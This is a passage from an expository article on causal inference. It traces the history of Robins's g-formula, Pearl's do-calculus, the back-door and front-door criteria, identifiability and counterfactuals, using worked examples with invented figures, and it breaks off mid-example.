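Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of workers exposed to dust in their first year fall ill, compared with 20% of those not exposed. Among the workers exposed in the first year, 90% of the healthy ones are exposed again in the second, compared with 20% of the sick ones. Workers who avoid dust in the first year also avoid it in the second. The probability of dying within ten years is 0.1, plus 0.3 for workers who fell ill, plus 0.1 for those exposed in the second year.

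To find the effect of two years of exposure, we drop the factors for both exposures and keep those for illness and death:

P(death | do(exposed, exposed)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32

P(death | do(unexposed, unexposed)) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16

So the dust raises the risk of death by 16 percentage points. A direct comparison finds only 8 points. Among workers with two years of exposure, just 13% had fallen ill (0.08 out of 0.62), so about 24% die, compared with 16% of the unexposed. Comparing sick workers with sick workers and healthy with healthy gives 10 points, which is still too low because it leaves out the deaths that the dust causes by making people ill. Illness is a confounder for the second exposure and an effect of the first, so neither controlling for it nor ignoring it gives the right answer. Robins's g-formula averages over illness at the rate that the first exposure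 would produce.

Robins expressed all this with event trees and potential outcomes. He assumed that at each stage, given a worker's history, exposure was as good as random. Pearl has called such conditions "opaque" and prefers assumptions about how observed variables are related, which a graph shows. But the graph did not change the formula, and Robins's version already covered whole sequences of treatments.

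### Who joined what, from 1988 to 1995?

The Carnegie Mellon group came across Bayesian networks in 1988. Scheines recalls that they soon recognised that their linear causal models were a special kind of Bayesian network, and that d-separation was the general link between causal structure and data they had been looking for. Their 1993 book says that Pearl's 1988 book showed them how to connect conditional independence with causal structure "quite generally". It adds that Nanny Wermuth, Steffen Lauritzen, Harri Kiiveri, Terry Speed and John Carlin had "already provided the foundations for a rigorous study of causal inference" in papers of the early 1980s, on which Pearl's work drew.

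According to Scheines, the group first stated coherently in 1989 that an intervention erases the arrows into the variable it sets, though he adds that Haavelmo had anticipated this in 1943. He illustrates the rule with a chain from exposure to infection to symptoms. If doctors control who becomes infected, the probability they impose replaces P(infection | exposure), while P(exposure) and P(symptoms | infection) stay the same. The imposed value can be random, so the rule also covers a policy that only makes infection rarer.

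Pearl gives a later date, 1991. In his interview on the history of the field, he says Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines derived Robins's formula that year by applying the Strotz and Wold operation to graphs. In *Causality* he recalls a lecture Spirtes gave the same year at a congress in Uppsala, where one slide showed how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable. Pearl writes that this slide, combined with deterministic structural equations, gave him the key to his own account. The two dates are compatible because Scheines is describing when the group worked out the idea and Pearl when he encountered it. On either date, the Carnegie Mellon group had the graphical version before Pearl published his.

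The 1993 book states the formula as the Manipulation Theorem. It also reports that the statistician Stephen Fienberg, who had joined the group for a seminar on graphical models, conjectured it independently in 1991. Also in 1993, Marek Druzdzel and Herbert Simon started from the equations. They extended Simon's old account of causal ordering to Bayesian networks, and argued that a network's arrows are causal when each variable's equation describes a real mechanism.

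Pearl's first published version, also from 1993, represented interventions by extra variables in the graph. In his 1995 paper, he replaced these variables with functions and represented interventions by deleting equations. He credited Strotz and Wold with the deletion, and noted that the truncated factorisation can also be obtained from Robins's g-formula and from the Manipulation Theorem. The paper appeared in *Biometrika*, a leading statistics journal. Pearl recalls that its editor, Dawid, overruled all the negative reviewers.

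Robins therefore has the best claim to the formula, and the Carnegie Mellon group to its graphical form. Pearl and Verma made the functions completely general while keeping them tied to a graph. Pearl turned the deletion of an equation into a notation, which he could then build a calculus on. Because the model contains functions, it also covers potential outcomes. For example, a plot's yield if the farmer fertilises it is the value that the yield equation gives when X = 1.

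### Interventions as extra nodes

Although Dawid published Pearl's paper, he thinks that the functions are unnecessary for predicting the effects of interventions. His alternative keeps Pearl's earlier idea of adding a variable to the graph. In the tutoring example, a new node F has a single arrow, into X. It takes one of three values:

- If F is "idle", the school does nothing, and X depends on Z as before.
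- If F = 1, every student gets a tutor, so X = 1 whatever Z is.
- If F = 0, nobody does, so X = 0 whatever Z is.

F labels the situation, or "regime", that the students are in, and is not random. The effect of giving everyone a tutor is then the ordinary conditional probability P(Y = 1 | F = 1), which is 0.50 as before.

The causal assumptions become statements of independence. In this example there are two:

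1. Z is independent of F, so the school's policy does not change how many students are well-off.
2. Y is independent of F given X and Z, so a student with a given background and a tutor has the same chance of passing whether the family hired the tutor or the school supplied one.

D-separation finds both in the graph. It also shows why seeing X differs from setting X. Given X alone, Y is not independent of F, because X is a collider on the path F → X ← Z → Y, and knowing X opens that path. A student who has a tutor is probably well-off if F is idle, but if F = 1, having a tutor is not evidence about the student's family.

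The extra node also makes the direction of an arrow matter. The networks fire → smoke and smoke → fire can represent the same joint distribution. Suppose a node F, with an arrow into smoke, represents someone clearing the smoke or producing it with a machine. In F → smoke ← fire, F is independent of fire, so clearing the smoke doesn't affect the fire. In F → smoke → fire, F affects fire through smoke, so clearing the smoke would make a fire less likely.

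Dawid sees two practical advantages in representing interventions as nodes. An analyst needs to add nodes only for variables that someone might actually set, and so makes fewer assumptions. The nodes can also represent imperfect interventions, such as one that only partly succeeds or that disturbs several variables at once.

Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, replied that he had used such nodes to introduce his operator in 1993 because statisticians were suspicious of causal language and the nodes seemed safer. He dropped them because he thinks the arrows already contain the information needed to place them. In the fire example, nobody could know where to attach F without first knowing that fire causes smoke. Pearl also thinks that people judge arrows more reliably than lists of independences. He writes that after 37 years of working with Dawid's notation, he still cannot tell by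 looking at such a list whether he has left something out. He suggests that people store causal knowledge as "who listens to whom", and that a function expresses this idea precisely.

Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, answered that Pearl had misunderstood him. He starts with a graph that already has the nodes, rather than attaching them to a purely observational graph. He argues that Pearl's graph is the same thing with the nodes left out and "taken as understood", which makes it easier to overlook the assumptions the nodes represent. He finds the error variables "mysterious" and cannot see how a function makes "listening" any clearer. In another reply that year, Dawid wrote that he had been exploring his approach for over 20 years, with disappointingly little effect.

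Both methods give the same probabilities for interventions from the same graph, so the disagreement there is smaller than its tone suggests. Dawid is right that the truncated factorisation does not require functions. But a comparison of probabilities can miss an effect that a function captures. Heckerman and Shachter, in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, first published in 1994, give the example of a bet on a fair coin. Someone who bets on heads wins with probability 1/2, and so does someone who bets on tails, yet on any particular toss the choice of bet decides whether the person wins. A graph of probabilities shows this only if it includes the coin as a variable. Heckerman and Shachter therefore defined causes by whether a variable would end up in the same state whatever the decision maker chose, and not just with the same probability.

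### Do the other equations stay as they were?

Both methods assume that when someone sets X, every other variable still responds to its parents as before. Economists called an equation with this property autonomous, and philosophers usually call the assumption modularity. The assumption does not follow from the observed data. Dawid points out that, logically, how a system behaves when left alone need not be connected to how it behaves when someone disturbs it.

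The tutoring example shows how the assumption can fail. With the figures above, 40% of all students pass. Suppose the examiners ensure this by moving the pass mark every year. The model predicts that giving everyone a tutor would raise the pass rate to 50%, but the examiners would raise the pass mark to keep the rate at 40%. The equation for Y describes students' chances correctly only while the equation for X stays in place, and data from the years before the change would not reveal the problem, however much of it there was.

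Dawid's own example is a fixed quantity of gas, whose pressure, volume and temperature obey the law PV = kNT, where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. Suppose a piston halves the volume. If the piston moves slowly, heat escapes, the temperature stays the same and the pressure doubles. If it moves too fast for heat to escape, the gas heats up, and for a gas of single atoms the pressure rises by a factor of 2^(5/3), or about 3.2. So "the effect of volume on pressure" has no single value until someone specifies how the volume changes. One repair is to add the piston's speed to the model as a cause of temperature. The gas law then holds in both cases, and the two interventions differ in a variable that the model contains.

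The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has made the best-known case against modularity. Her example is a car's carburettor, in which air flows through a chamber and mixes with petrol. Several of the carburettor's causal relationships depend on the chamber's shape, so an engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one also changes others. Cartwright concludes that many causal systems are not modular, and that a theory of causation should not require them to be.

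Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, whose defence of modularity Cartwright had criticised in 2002, published a reply in 2004. They hold that two equations describe separate mechanisms only if it is possible, at least in principle, to interfere with one mechanism and not the other. If every way of changing one relationship also changes the other, the equations have divided up the system wrongly. This protects the principle, but it also makes modularity part of what it means for the equations to be causally correct, so an analyst cannot assume it just because the equations fit the data.

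Cartwright's example is also less damaging to the do-operator than it first appears, because a variable can be set without redesigning the mechanism that normally controls it. An engineer could hold the airflow at a chosen level with an external pump and leave the chamber's shape alone, and the other relationships might well still hold. As with the gas, whether they do depends on how the intervention works. But Cartwright does show that do(X = x) can be a poor description of an actual policy if the only available way of changing X also changes something else.

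Pearl has a more general answer to people who object that some interventions are impossible. He treats do(X = x) as an operation on the model, so he can say that the moon causes the tides even though nobody can move it. This answer covers variables that nobody can set, but it doesn't deal with the examiners, who can and would respond. Dawid complains that users of structural equations never check whether replacing an equation with a constant matches what a real intervention does. "Never" is probably too strong, since economists have worried about autonomy since Haavelmo's time, but the formalism does make it easy to take this step without thinking.

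Evidence for the assumption has to come from knowing the particular case. Suppose the school had assigned tutors by lottery all along, with an 80% chance for well-off students and 20% for the rest. Students with tutors would then differ from other students of the same background only by luck. As Dawid argues for randomised treatments in general, it would be reasonable to expect their pass rates to carry over to students whom the school assigns a tutor without a lottery. There is much less reason to expect this if families hire the tutors themselves, because the parents who pay for a tutor may also be the ones who help with homework.

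## When can data without an experiment give the effect of an intervention?

To use the truncated factorisation, an analyst must have measured every parent of X. If some parents are missing from the data, as they usually are, the rest of the graph determines whether the data can still give the effect.

An effect P(y | do(x)) is identifiable if the assumed graph and the distribution of the observed variables together determine its value. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) states this as a requirement that every pair of structural causal models with the same graph and the same observed distribution also agree on P(y | do(x)). If even one pair disagrees, the data cannot determine the effect, however many cases they contain.

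### The back-door criterion

Pearl's first general test, published in 1993, concerns paths between X and Y that begin with an arrow into X. These are back-door paths, and any association they carry is not an effect of X. A set of measured variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if

1. no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
2. Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

The effect is then

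P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

where Σ_z means adding up over all values of z. Statisticians had used this adjustment formula for a long time. It differs from the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) only in its weights, which are P(z) and not P(z | x). In the tutoring example, the first set of weights gives the pass rate of 50% under do(X = 1), and the second gives the 62% seen among students with tutors.

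The criterion gave analysts a way to choose Z. Suppose nobody has recorded family wealth, but apart from any effect through tutoring, wealth affects exam results only through the primary school a student attended. The back-door path is then tutor ← wealth → primary school → result. Adjusting for primary school blocks this path, so the analyst doesn't need data on wealth, even though wealth is a parent of X.

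The criterion can also rule out controlling for a variable. Suppose ambitious parents hire tutors and go to school open evenings, and children who love the subject get their parents to go to open evenings and are also more likely to pass. Attendance is then a collider on the path tutor ← ambition → attendance ← interest → result. If that is the only back-door path, the plain comparison between tutored and untutored children is correct, and controlling for attendance biases it. Many analysts would control for attendance because it comes before the tutoring and correlates with both tutoring and results.

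The corresponding condition for potential outcomes is Rubin's independence assumption, as he and Paul Rosenbaum formulated it in 1983. Pearl called the two conditions equivalent. The sociologist Michael Sobel objected that they are equivalent only if P(y | do(x)) is the same as the probability that the potential outcome equals y. Pearl accepted this and answered that the structural equations make the two probabilities the same.

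### The three rules of the do-calculus

Back-door adjustment fails when an unmeasured variable directly affects both X and Y. Pearl's example was smoking (X) and lung cancer (Y), with a hypothetical gene (U) that causes cancer and also a craving for nicotine. Nobody has measured the gene, so nothing can block the path X ← U → Y. But suppose smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and researchers have measured the tar (Z). The graph is then

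X → Z → Y, with X ← U → Y

and the effect of smoking turns out to be identifiable. Pearl showed this in 1995 with the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. Each rule has a condition, which the analyst checks by d-separation in a graph with some arrows erased. Tucci (2013), in *Introduction to Judea Pearl's Do-Calculus*, has handy names for the two kinds of erasing: "uprooting" a variable removes the arrows into it, and "mowing" it removes the arrows out of it.

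In the rules below, A is whatever someone has already set, B is the variable in question, and C is anything else observed. A and C may be empty.

**Rule 1** lets us drop an observation. P(y | do(a), b, c) = P(y | do(a), c) if A and C d-separate B from Y after we delete the arrows into A. This is ordinary d-separation, applied to the system after the intervention.

**Rule 2, exchanging an action and an observation.** P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), b, c) if A and C d-separate B from Y after we delete the arrows into A and the arrows out of B. Deleting the arrows out of B leaves only its back-door paths. If those are all blocked, any remaining association between B and Y is an effect of B, so observing B gives the same distribution for Y as setting it.

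**Rule 3** lets us drop an action: P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), c) if A and C d-separate B from Y after we remove the arrows into A and B. Setting B then has no effect on Y.

Rule 3 has an exception: a variable in B keeps its incoming arrows if it is an ancestor of something in C. To see why, suppose that smoking is harmless, that the gene causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking stains the fingers. Stained fingers are then a sign of the gene, and so of cancer, among people left to themselves, but not among people forced to smoke. So once we know that someone's fingers are stained, their probability of cancer depends on whether they were forced to smoke, even though smoking has no effect on cancer.

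Stephen Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes wrote in their comment on Pearl's paper that the rules follow from the causal Markov condition alone if one treats an intervention as an extra variable.

### Deriving the front-door formula

Freni, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions*, set out the derivation in seven steps, starting from P(y | do(x)). In the smoking graph they are:

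1. Split by tar, using ordinary probability: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x)).
2. Rule 2: P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x). After we mow X, the only path from X to Z is X ← U → Y ← Z, and the collider Y blocks it.
3. Rule 2, turning an observation into an action: P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)). After we uproot X and mow Z, no path connects Z to Y.
4. Rule 3: P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z)). After we uproot both, X has no connections left.
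5. Split by smoking, using ordinary probability: P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | do(z), x′) × P(x′ | do(z)).
6. Rule 3: P(x′ | do(z)) = P(x′). After we uproot Z, the collider Y blocks the only path from Z to X.
7. Rule 2: P(y | do(z), x′) = P(y | z, x′). After we mow Z, the only path is Z ← X ← U → Y, and X blocks it.

Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) × Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′)

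The inner sum over x′ includes both smokers and non-smokers, whatever value x someone sets. Steps 5 to 7 are back-door adjustment for the effect of tar on cancer, with smoking as the control variable. The formula combines the effect of smoking on tar with the effect of tar on cancer, each of which can be estimated separately from the data. Textbooks on experiments warned against controlling for anything that the treatment affects, but here tar, which smoking affects, makes the estimate possible.

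The derivation never uses Rule 1. Huang and Valtorta showed in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that Rule 1 is redundant, because wherever it applies, Rule 2 can turn the observation into an action and Rule 3 can then delete the action.

In general, the front-door criterion requires that Z intercept every directed path from X to Y, that no back-door path from X to Z be open, and that X block every back-door path from Z to Y. These conditions are sufficient for the front-door formula to hold, but Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, prove that only the first is necessary. They also give a weaker set of conditions under which the formula still holds.

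### Smoking, tar and cancer in numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that half the population smokes.

| | Share with tar | Cancer rate without tar | Cancer rate with tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Smokers | 90% | 50% | 60% |

Cancer occurs in 59% of smokers (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6) and 11% of non-smokers (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2), an observed difference of 48 percentage points.

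For the front-door formula we first find the effect of tar. If everyone had tar, the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40, and if nobody had, it would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. Then we bring in the effect of smoking on tar:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.39

P(cancer | do(not smoke)) = 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.31

So smoking raises the cancer rate by only 8 points, and the gene accounts for the other 40. We can check this with a model in which half the population carries the gene, all carriers smoke, and nobody else does. The risk of cancer is 10%, plus 10 points for tar and 40 for the gene. This model reproduces the table exactly. If everyone in it had to smoke, 90% would have tar and half would still carry the gene, so the cancer rate would be 10 + 9 + 20 = 39%, the same as the formula's result.

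But the table would also fit if there were no such gene and smoking itself added the 40 points by some route other than tar. *Causal identification with Y₀* (2025), which describes identification software, uses a graph of this kind as its first example. The formula for the effect in that graph reduces to the plain conditional probability, so smoking would raise the cancer rate by all 48 points. The same data can therefore give an effect of 8 or 48 points, depending entirely on which arrows the analyst leaves out.

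(None of this casts doubt on the real danger of smoking. Rosenbaum pointed out in the same discussion that the evidence on heavy smoking and lung cancer holds up even if smokers and non-smokers differ a good deal in other ways.)

### Would anyone believe the diagram?

*Biometrika* printed Pearl's paper with comments from other researchers, several of whom criticized this example. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth noted that it needs the strong assumptions that smoking acts only through tar and that the hidden gene has no direct effect on tar. They wrote that situations where one could assume this with any confidence "seem likely to be exceptional". They had similar doubts about the back-door criterion and thought epidemiologists were wise to be cautious about calling a risk factor a cause.

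Pearl had written that the method works provided smoking affects cancer only through tar. Guido Imbens and Rubin called this misleading, because the diagram also rules out a hidden common cause of smoking and tar. Smokers might be more likely to live in cities, where they breathe in tar from polluted air, or to spend time with other smokers. Imbens and Rubin feared that such diagrams could "easily lull the researcher into a false sense of confidence".

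City living would damage both halves of the formula. In the first half, tar that came from the air would be counted as an effect of smoking. The second half estimates the effect of tar on cancer by controlling for smoking. Because smoking would be a collider between city living and the gene, controlling for it would open the path tar ← city → smoking ← gene → cancer. A researcher who had recorded where people lived could correct both problems by applying the formula separately to city and country and averaging the results, but only if nothing else affected both smoking and tar.

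Pearl apologised for mentioning only one of the assumptions, but denied that the diagram hid the others. He replied that a missing link between smoking and tar "stands out as vividly as can be", and that every unconnected pair of variables prompts the researcher to ask whether something is missing. He compared fearing graphs to being afraid to teach physics students calculus in case they forget its assumptions.

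Rosenbaum gave a real case from the Coronary Drug Project, a randomised trial of the drug clofibrate. Total mortality was similar in the clofibrate and placebo groups. In the clofibrate group, 15% of the patients who took their pills faithfully died within five years, against 25% of those who did not. In the placebo group, the figures were 15% and 28%. Someone who drew the chain assignment → amount taken → survival might conclude from the clofibrate figures alone that the drug works. Pearl replied that Rosenbaum had drawn the wrong diagram, since whatever makes patients take their pills may also affect their survival, and that the chain implies an independence which the trial's data contradict.

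Both replies are correct about the mathematics, but they don't answer Cox and Wermuth's point about how often anyone can defend such a diagram. Later practice has mostly supported Cox and Wermuth. According to *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025), the criterion has received little attention, mainly because its assumptions seem too restrictive, though epidemiologists have recently begun to apply it. In 1995 Robins separated the two issues, calling the rules "remarkable and path-breaking" but the beliefs that researchers must rely on to leave out arrows "often shaky".

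### A graph with no formula

If nobody has measured the tar, the smoking graph shrinks to X → Y with X ← U → Y. Pearl called this pattern a bow, because he drew the hidden cause as a dashed arc over the arrow. We can prove that an effect is not identifiable by finding two models with the same graph and the same data but different effects. In both models of the following pair, U is a fair coin (0 or 1) and X = U.

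- In model A, Y is 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6X.
- In model B, Y is 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6U.

(Model A makes no use of its arrow from U to Y, nor model B of its arrow from X to Y, but an arrow only allows an effect and does not require one.) Since X always equals U when nobody intervenes, the two models produce identical data:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 40% | 10% |
| X = 1 | 10% | 40% |

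Setting X from outside has different effects in the two models. In model A, P(Y = 1) is 0.8 under do(X = 1) and 0.2 under do(X = 0), an effect of 0.6. In model B, it is 0.5 under both interventions, so the effect is 0. Both models produce the same table, so no formula applied to the table alone can give the correct effect for both.

The data narrow the range of possible effects a little. Under do(X = 1), the half of the population that already has X = 1 behaves as before and contributes 0.4 to P(Y = 1). The other half could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, so P(Y = 1) lies between 0.4 and 0.9. By the same argument, P(Y = 1) lies between 0.1 and 0.6 under do(X = 0). The effect is therefore between −0.2 and 0.8, so it could be positive or negative.

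Adding an arrow to a causal graph never makes an unidentifiable effect identifiable, because each arrow only removes assumptions. Measuring a variable between the cause and the outcome can help, as measuring tar does in Pearl's example of smoking and lung cancer.

### The completeness results of 2006

In 1995 Pearl did not know whether his three rules were enough to derive every effect that can be worked out without an experiment. An analyst who failed to find a derivation could not tell whether none existed or whether they had missed it. There was also no set order for applying the rules.

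Jin Tian and Pearl took the decisive step towards an algorithm in 2002. They sorted the observed variables into groups, now called c-components, such that two variables belong to the same group if a chain of hidden common causes links them. In the smoking graph, smoking and cancer form one group and tar forms another. The joint distribution then splits into one factor for each group:

P(x, z, y) = P(z | x) × [P(x) × P(y | x, z)]

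Each factor is the distribution its group of variables would have if someone set all the other variables. The first is the distribution of tar when smoking and cancer are set, and the second is the distribution of smoking and cancer when tar is set.

Ilya Shpitser and Pearl built the ID algorithm on this in 2006. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026), in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*, describe it as a procedure of seven lines that calls itself on smaller and smaller problems. Leaving out some details, it works like this:

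1. Discard every variable that is not an ancestor of the outcome.
2. Take out the variables to be set, sort the rest into groups, and treat each group as a separate problem.
3. If a group was part of a larger one before step 2, compute the larger group's factor and start again inside it.
4. Stop with a formula when there is nothing left to set. Report failure if the remaining variables, including some still to be set, are all ancestors of the outcome and form a single group.

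Removing smoking leaves tar and cancer in separate groups. Tar's factor is P(z | x). Cancer was originally in a group with smoking, and that group's factor is P(x) × P(y | x, z). Inside that group tar is fixed, so smoking is no longer an ancestor of cancer, and the algorithm discards smoking by summing over its values. Multiplying the two results and summing over tar gives the front-door formula. In the bow, X and Y form a single group and X is an ancestor of Y, so the algorithm can neither discard X nor split the group, and it reports failure.

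It also handles graphs where few people would guess the answer. In the eelworm example, researchers can count the worms before fumigation (Z₁), after it (Z₂) and at the end of the season (Z₃). Last year's population and the number of birds remain unknown. These hidden variables put X, Z₁ and Z₃ in one group and leave Z₂ and the yield Y each on their own. The effect of fumigation on the yield is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z₂, z₃) × P(z₂ | x, z₁) × Σ_x′ P(z₃ | x′, z₁, z₂) × P(x′, z₁)

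where the first sum runs over all three counts. Pearl had given this formula in 1995, and had pointed out that a hidden common cause of the yield and the final count would make the effect unidentifiable. The groups explain why: the yield would then join the same group as fumigation, which affects it directly.

The number of calls the algorithm makes grows at most with roughly the square of the number of variables, so it can handle large graphs. More importantly, it is complete, meaning it finds a formula whenever one exists. Huang and Valtorta reached the same conclusion independently in 2006 with a closely related algorithm. They then showed that the do-calculus and ordinary probability can reproduce every step of their algorithm, so the three rules are complete too. If an effect has no derivation, two models like A and B exist for it, and finding a formula requires further assumptions or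 data. Pearl wrote in 2012 that this "closes the chapter" on identifying effects from a graph without assumptions about the form of the equations.

### What completeness does not promise

All of these methods take the graph as given. The algorithm would return 8 points for one smoking diagram and 48 for the other, with no sign of a problem. Some graphs have testable consequences, but these two fit every possible table of smoking, tar and cancer equally or almost equally well. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) stresses that every causal conclusion from observational data rests on some causal assumption that such data cannot test. Wu and Robeva add that researchers rarely know a system well enough to draw the whole graph. This is one reason to keep using simple criteria like the back-door, which require knowing only parts of the graph.

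An identifiable effect can still be hard to estimate. The front-door calculation depends on data from smokers without tar and non-smokers with it. In a sample of 1,000 people with the figures above, there would be about 50 of each. If 99% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers had tar, there would be about five of each, and the estimated effect of tar would be mostly noise. If all smokers and no non-smokers had tar, the formula would require cancer rates for groups that do not exist.

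An effect that is not identifiable from a graph alone may become identifiable under further assumptions. Suppose a school gives out tutoring vouchers by lottery, while unmeasured motivation affects both the hours of tutoring and the exam score. Hours and score form a bow, so the effect is not identifiable from the graph, even with the voucher included. But suppose also that the score is a linear function of the hours plus a disturbance, and that the voucher affects scores only through the hours. If winners take 2 more hours a week on average and score 6 points more, each weekly hour adds 3 points. Economists call the voucher an instrumental variable. The linear equation is needed because it makes the gain per hour the same for every student. Without it, the students who respond to a voucher might gain more from tutoring than the rest. Imbens and Rubin preferred a weaker assumption, that nobody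 takes less tutoring because of winning. They noted that this assumption is hard to express in a graph, and it gives the average effect only for students whose tutoring depends on the voucher.

In 2026, Freni and colleagues showed that a method that can find one correct formula for an effect can't necessarily check whether another formula is also correct. For example, if the graph is X → Z → Y and a measured variable C is a common cause of X and Y, the ID algorithm returns the adjustment formula for C. If C is instead a common effect of X and Y, it returns P(y | x). Each of these formulas is wrong in the other graph. The front-door formula is right in both, but the algorithm returns it in neither, so a researcher who didn't know whether C was a cause or an effect would miss the one formula that works either way. They propose checking a candidate formula by generating many random models that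 fit the graph and looking for one where the formula fails.

The other result concerns data from surveys that each measured only some of the variables. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, give the first general definition of completeness and confirm that the 2006 result satisfies it. They then consider the graph W ← X ← U → Z → T, where U is hidden and three surveys have measured one pair each, (X, Z), (X, T) and (Z, W). Together, these surveys determine the joint distribution of W and T, but the do-calculus cannot derive it.

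The proof by Kivva and colleagues uses variables that take the values −1 and 1 equally often. The correlation of W with T then equals the correlation of X with T, times that of Z with W, divided by that of X with Z. If those three correlations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the answer is 0.05. If X and Z are uncorrelated, the right answer is 0, but the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Kivva and colleagues prove that no single formula made of sums, products and ratios works in every case, and the do-calculus can produce only formulas of that kind. A researcher could handle this example by treating the uncorrelated case separately. But it shows that the guarantee of 2006 does not extend to every combination of partial data, and nobody yet has a complete method for such combinations in general.

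## What do the equations add that the graph alone cannot say?

A graph and a table of probabilities are enough for every result in the previous section, but they often can't answer a question about a particular case, such as whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Such a question is about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen.

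### Two drugs with the same trial results

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a patient takes a drug (X = 1) or not (X = 0), and Y = 1 means that the patient recovers. The disturbance U is another fair coin. Here are two possible equations for Y (a new pair, unrelated to models A and B in the previous section):

- Model A: Y = U.
- Model B: Y = X xor U, which is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1.

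| | Recovers without the drug | Recovers with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, U = 0 | No | No |
| Model A, U = 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Model B, U = 0 | No | Yes |
| Model B, U = 1 | Yes | No |

In model A the drug does nothing, while in model B it cures half of the patients and stops the other half from recovering. Yet in both models half of the patients recover, whether everyone takes the drug, nobody does, or the coin flip determines who does. Both models also fit the graph X → Y with the same probabilities, although the arrow is unnecessary in model A.

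If a patient took the drug and recovered, U must be 1 in model A, so the patient would have recovered anyway. In model B, U must be 0, so the patient would have stayed ill without the drug. A larger trial would not help to choose between the models, because nobody can both take the drug and go without it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar pair of models for a patient who died after treatment. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the treatment was fatal.

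### Update, change, recompute

If the equations are known, Pearl's method answers such questions in three steps:

1. Use what actually happened to update the probabilities of the disturbances.
2. Replace the equation of the variable in question, as for an intervention.
3. Recompute the outcome with the updated disturbances.

The disturbances have the same values in the hypothetical case as in the actual one because they represent everything about the person that the change would not affect.

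Suppose, with invented figures, that weekly hours of tutoring affect a student's exam score both directly and through the number of exercises the student does:

Practice = 2 × Hours + e_P

Score = 40 + 4 × Hours + 3 × Practice + e_S

Lena had 1 hour of tutoring, did 5 exercises and scored 65. To find what she would have scored with 3 hours, we first solve for her disturbances: e_P = 5 − 2 = 3 and e_S = 65 − 40 − 4 − 15 = 6. We then set Hours to 3 and recompute. Her practice becomes 6 + 3 = 9 exercises, and her score becomes 40 + 12 + 27 + 6 = 85. Both disturbances average zero, so if the school gave every student 3 hours, the average score would be 70. Lena would do better because she practises more than most students and scores higher than her practice explains.

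In a linear model the facts determine the disturbances exactly, but in other models they may only narrow the range of possible values. In the earlier yes-or-no model of tutoring, a student passed if e_Y, a random number between 0 and 1, was below 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.4Z. If a well-off student without a tutor fails, e_Y must be at least 0.5. With a tutor the threshold would have been 0.7, so the student would have passed if e_Y lay between 0.5 and 0.7. Given that the student failed, the probability of that is 0.2/0.5, or 40%.

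This answer depends on the equation as well as on the probabilities. Suppose instead that each student has two unrelated random numbers, one used if the student has a tutor and the other if not. The pass rates stay the same under every intervention, but the probability that this student would have passed is now 70%.

### What the probabilities can still settle

In *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994), Balke and Pearl worked out how much an analyst can infer without knowing the equations. Their method relies on the fact that a disturbance, however complicated, can make a yes-or-no outcome respond to a yes-or-no cause in only four ways.

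In their example, Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and 10% of those she misses. Tonight neither of them came, and we want the probability that Bob would have come if Ann had. On any given night, Bob is set to "always come", "never come", do the "same as Ann", or do the "opposite". "Always come" and "same as Ann" together have probability 0.9, and "always come" and "opposite" together have probability 0.1. So "always come" has a probability of at most 0.1, and "same as Ann" has a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. Bob's absence tonight leaves only "never come" and "same as Ann", which together have probability 0.9. He would have come with Ann only if he was set to "same as Ann", so the probability we want is between 0.8/0.9, about 89%, and 100%. It is 100% if Bob always does what Ann does except when he is angry with her and does the opposite, because tonight he did the same as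 she did.

For larger problems, Balke and Pearl find the highest and lowest possible answers by linear programming, a standard method for maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. They applied it to trials in which some people do not take the treatment assigned to them. A person can respond to the assignment in four ways and to the treatment in four ways, which makes 16 types of people. The bounds on the average effect hold whatever the hidden factors are, and no tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions.

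The same method can give bounds for one person, as in their fictional lawsuit. A company mails samples of PeptAid, an antacid, to randomly chosen households. The data imply that taking PeptAid lowers the average risk of an ulcer by 15 to 23 percentage points. But Mr Smith, who received a sample, took it and developed an ulcer, sues the company. Two of the figures decide his case:

- Of the people sent a sample, 67% did not take PeptAid and developed an ulcer.
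- Of the people not sent one, 32% did not take PeptAid and stayed healthy.

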